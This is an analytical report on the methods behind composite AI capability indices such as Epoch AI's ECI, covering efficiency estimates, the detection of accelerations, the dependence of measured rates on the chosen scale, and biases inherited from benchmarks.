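Compute and techniques have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k by comparing Meta's Llama models of different sizes within the same generation, since these share techniques and data. They got an average of 0.168 across three generations. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

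Mertens and colleagues' estimate from MMLU-Pro was a 7.5-fold gain over about 19 months. The figures are easier to compare over equal periods:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 6-fold | 17-fold |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6-fold | 7.5-fold |
| MATH Level 5 | 4.5-fold | 11-fold |

Several differences in data and method could make the composite's figure higher. Ho and colleagues measured progress among the best models of each period, while Mertens and colleagues averaged over 809 models, most open and many small. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, but Ho and colleagues' data include later ones such as Grok 4 and GPT-5. These models use extra computation while answering, and the resulting gains look like more efficient training. Mertens and colleagues also separated techniques shared by the whole field from each developer's private advantage,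 while b combines the two.

The composite's estimate is also very uncertain. With b rising by 0.297 a year, the k of 0.20 estimated from Llama 2 implies a 4.4-fold yearly gain, while the k of 0.12 estimated from Llama 3.1 implies a 12-fold gain. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs, and their full range of estimates runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

Other methods applied to the same composite give very different results. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known training compute, the yearly gain at the frontier was 2.7-fold. When they fitted ability to compute and release date together, which is closer to what Mertens and colleagues did, the gain was about 20-fold. The choice of method therefore matters more here than the choice between a composite and MMLU-Pro. A composite measures ability over a longer range, but it doesn't help separate the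 effects of compute and technique.

### Detecting an acceleration

To look for a change in speed, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the abilities of record-setting models and estimated from the data where the lines meet. The break came in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. This speedup of 1.95 times was just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for detecting an acceleration.

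Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* similarly reports that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It extends the data back to December 2021 but notes that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The two analyses use much the same scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

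METR's time horizon is more independent. It also shows an acceleration, but a smaller and later one, of 40% in October 2024. If each doubling of the time horizon always corresponded to the same number of ECI points, both measures would speed up by the same percentage at the same time. Either that relation changed or the estimates of the acceleration are imprecise. They probably are imprecise, because there are few early data points. The 90% interval for GPT-4's ECI runs from 121 to 130, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the pace before the acceleration.

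Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, on four measures of progress. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data closely.

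The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the trend best, with these models starting with a jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear whether the change was sudden or gradual.

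The fourth measure came from a single benchmark, WeirdML, and showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on these conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, so developers can easily train models on them. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

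Epoch AI's later analysis finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The pace therefore did not increase again after reasoning models arrived. However, the index is a poor guide to changes over a few months. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year. If the errors in those two scores are independent, their 90% intervals allow for any rate from about 7 to 23 points a year. Using more models narrows this range, but a doubling of the pace could still take time to become clear.

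Ho and colleagues used a simulation to study how long the composite method would take to detect faster progress. They invented models and benchmarks with known abilities and difficulties, and made the models improve twice as fast from a chosen date. Each model received scores on only a quarter of the benchmarks, and the scores included random variation. When the acceleration applied to every model and the variation was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. With eight times as much variation, detection took about four times as long.

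The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no change of speed, it flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If progress doubled in speed in 10 of 100 periods and the method detected all 10, it would also flag about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

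The simulation also simplifies reality by assuming that a single ability determines every score and that progress speeds up on one date. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a real acceleration could be gradual.

### How the assumed curve sets the size of a step

All these measurements of speed treat one ECI point as the same improvement anywhere on the scale. This depends on the assumed logistic curve, which the scores alone cannot prove right.

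Suppose that someone replaces the ECI with a quantity S that doubles every 10 points:

S = 2^((ECI − 130) / 10)

The formula for a benchmark score then becomes

score = Sᵐ / (Sᵐ + Hᵐ)

where H is the benchmark's difficulty on the new scale and m depends on its slope. This is the old curve in different units, so it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. For a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the results are:

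| ECI | S | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 27% |
| 140 | 2 | 50% |
| 150 | 4 | 73% |

The two steps are equal on the ECI, but on S the second is twice as large as the first. Both scales fit any set of scores equally well, so scores can't show which one is right. As with Elo ratings in chess, a steady pace on one scale is an accelerating pace on the other.

A smooth change of scale can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. It can also change the size of a sharp break, but it cannot remove the break because it bends the whole trend gradually. Epoch AI could not tell a sharp break from a gradual acceleration, so whether the trend accelerates may still depend on the choice of scale.

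The forum post *General capability* makes this argument with a comparison to IQ. Rises from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are both 15 points because of how the scale is built, but they need not be equal gains in intelligence. Epoch AI similarly concedes that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

Ho and colleagues checked their choice of a logistic curve by also trying a function in which a score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% as ability increases and stays flat outside that range. The logistic curve had an R² of 0.864 and the alternative 0.868, and the two predicted held-out scores similarly well.

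This check shows that the logistic curve fits the scores as well as a plausible alternative, a straight line. It does not show that the two give the same speed of progress, because Ho and colleagues compared only the fits and did not report a yearly rate for the alternative. On a single test, the two rates can differ greatly. A rise from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 60% under the straight line, but twice as much under the logistic curve. A composite probably reduces the difference, because it combines overlapping benchmarks of different difficulty. At most levels of ability, some of them are in the middle of their range, where the two curves are most alike.

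### Stable rankings with an unstable rate

The choice of benchmarks can affect distances between models even when it hardly affects their order. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* tests how much this matters in practice. The study estimates how fast the price of AI falls when capability stays the same. Its capability scale comes from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks, with an item response model similar to Epoch AI's. Ten benchmarks that both older and newer models have taken link the generations. For each month from January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu fitted

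log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

β is the extra price of a more capable model. The month effects show how the price changes from month to month for a given capability.

Zhu then checked whether the linking benchmarks worked the same way for models from different years. On six of the nine he could test this way, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, models from some years scored higher or lower than their overall capability predicted. Newer models may have seen these tests in training, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

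When Zhu removed all six and rebuilt the scale, the ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The estimated fall in price changed much more. The table gives the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the price under three ways of handling the uncertainty in the capability scores:

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten links | Six removed | Difference (95% interval) |
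|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each score as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull uncertain scores towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw random values from each score's likely range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

In the top row, the estimated annual fall in price shrinks from 59% to 32%. In the bottom row, which uses the method Zhu chose before the analysis, the difference could be due to chance. But that method tends to underestimate the relation between price and capability, so it also tends to hide such a change. Zhu does not know which method is correct.

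The difference comes almost entirely from β, which fell from 1.00 to 0.48 when Zhu treated the scores as exact. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks, so removing them did not halve the measured growth in capability. The study shows that a composite can rank models with almost perfect consistency and still give very different answers in a calculation that uses the distances between models.

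Removing benchmarks at random from Ho and colleagues' composite had less effect. Over 100 random selections, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Random removal is a milder test than Zhu's because it seldom removes most of the benchmarks that share a fault or connect the same generations of models.

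### What composites inherit from their tests

Errors that benchmarks share do not cancel in a composite, so they can also distort the pace of progress it measures. If training on leaked questions added 3 points a year to models' scores on every test, an average of fifty tests would overstate the annual rise by 3 points, just as an average of two would.

Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of inflation by comparing benchmarks that at least one leading developer had publicly reported with benchmarks that none had. Developers may have worked to raise their scores on the reported ones. Among tests from 2024 or later, models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. That is between two and three months of progress at the usual pace, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The result is evidence against very large inflation on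 popular tests, but the comparison would miss inflation that affects both groups equally.

Composites also inherit gaps in coverage. The main analysis in Zhu's factor study did not include MMMU-Pro, so it had no test with images. The scale in *The Price of Intelligence* includes VideoMME and VPCT, but they supply only 88 of its 4,605 scores. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, designed to measure paid work, cover only 11 and 12 models, respectively. These tests are part of the composite, but together they have little influence on most models' results.

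The rules for building a composite can add further gaps. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that report Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena. Ho and colleagues think their selection of tests probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

A composite can fail to track an ability even when it includes a test of that ability. For five benchmarks with records of individual answers, Zhu estimated models' abilities from each benchmark alone and compared these estimates with his overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was 0.10. The overall scale therefore barely predicts which models are better at chess puzzles, and a rise in it would be weak evidence of progress on them.

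Another bias comes from choosing tests that models can partly do, since only these separate one model from another. Epoch AI therefore looks for tests that are not yet saturated and adds new ones as models improve. In July 2026, it added 13 benchmarks to its database and seven of those to the ECI.

This selection keeps the index sensitive, but it favours abilities that have already begun to improve. If five of ten equally important abilities were improving and the other five were stuck at zero, tests of the stuck abilities would contribute nothing to the comparison, and the composite would rise as if the five improving abilities were the only ones. *General capability* raises a similar concern, that researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do.

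More scores do make a composite more precise. Zhu's scale was most precise for the best models because developers and testers run them on more benchmarks, though Zhu had expected saturation to make it least precise for them. The typical error was about half as large for the top fifth of models as for the bottom fifth. Composites are therefore best suited to comparing recent leading models, and less reliable for the older and less tested models at the start of a long trend.

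### The ECI's 2026 trend beside real work

In the first half of 2026 the ECI rose at about its usual pace. Measures closer to practical work changed in different ways.

The most abrupt change was in computer security. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. Between March and June, the best ECI score rose only from 158.6 to 162.5, a rise close to its trend.

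Both can be accurate. Finding vulnerabilities may require a minimum level of ability, so steady improvement could make a model suddenly useful once it passes that level. The number of disclosures also depends on how many people use the model, how hard they look and how quickly companies publish. This number measures effects in the world, and it cannot show by itself that ability in computer security grew 3.5 times as fast.

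METR's time horizon would be a better check on the ECI, but METR has nearly run out of tasks that are long enough. The best models reached the 16-hour limit in the spring, so the time horizon could no longer show clearly whether progress on long software tasks had kept pace with the index.

Hong's trial of the two leading models on Epoch AI's own tasks suggests that performance on real work can also lag behind a composite score. But the trial tested two models at one point in time, so it does not measure how fast performance on such work is improving.

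Disagreement about speed is sharpest over AI research itself. According to Globaia, METR estimated in an independent assessment published on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. The public ECI followed a straight line from September 2024 into the summer of 2026, with no comparable acceleration.

The two results cover different models and periods. METR's assessment concerns one company in October 2026 and includes unreleased models. It also draws on a benchmark trend from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so it is not fully independent of composites. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The public index depends on published scores, so it would show an acceleration inside a company only after results for the new models came out.
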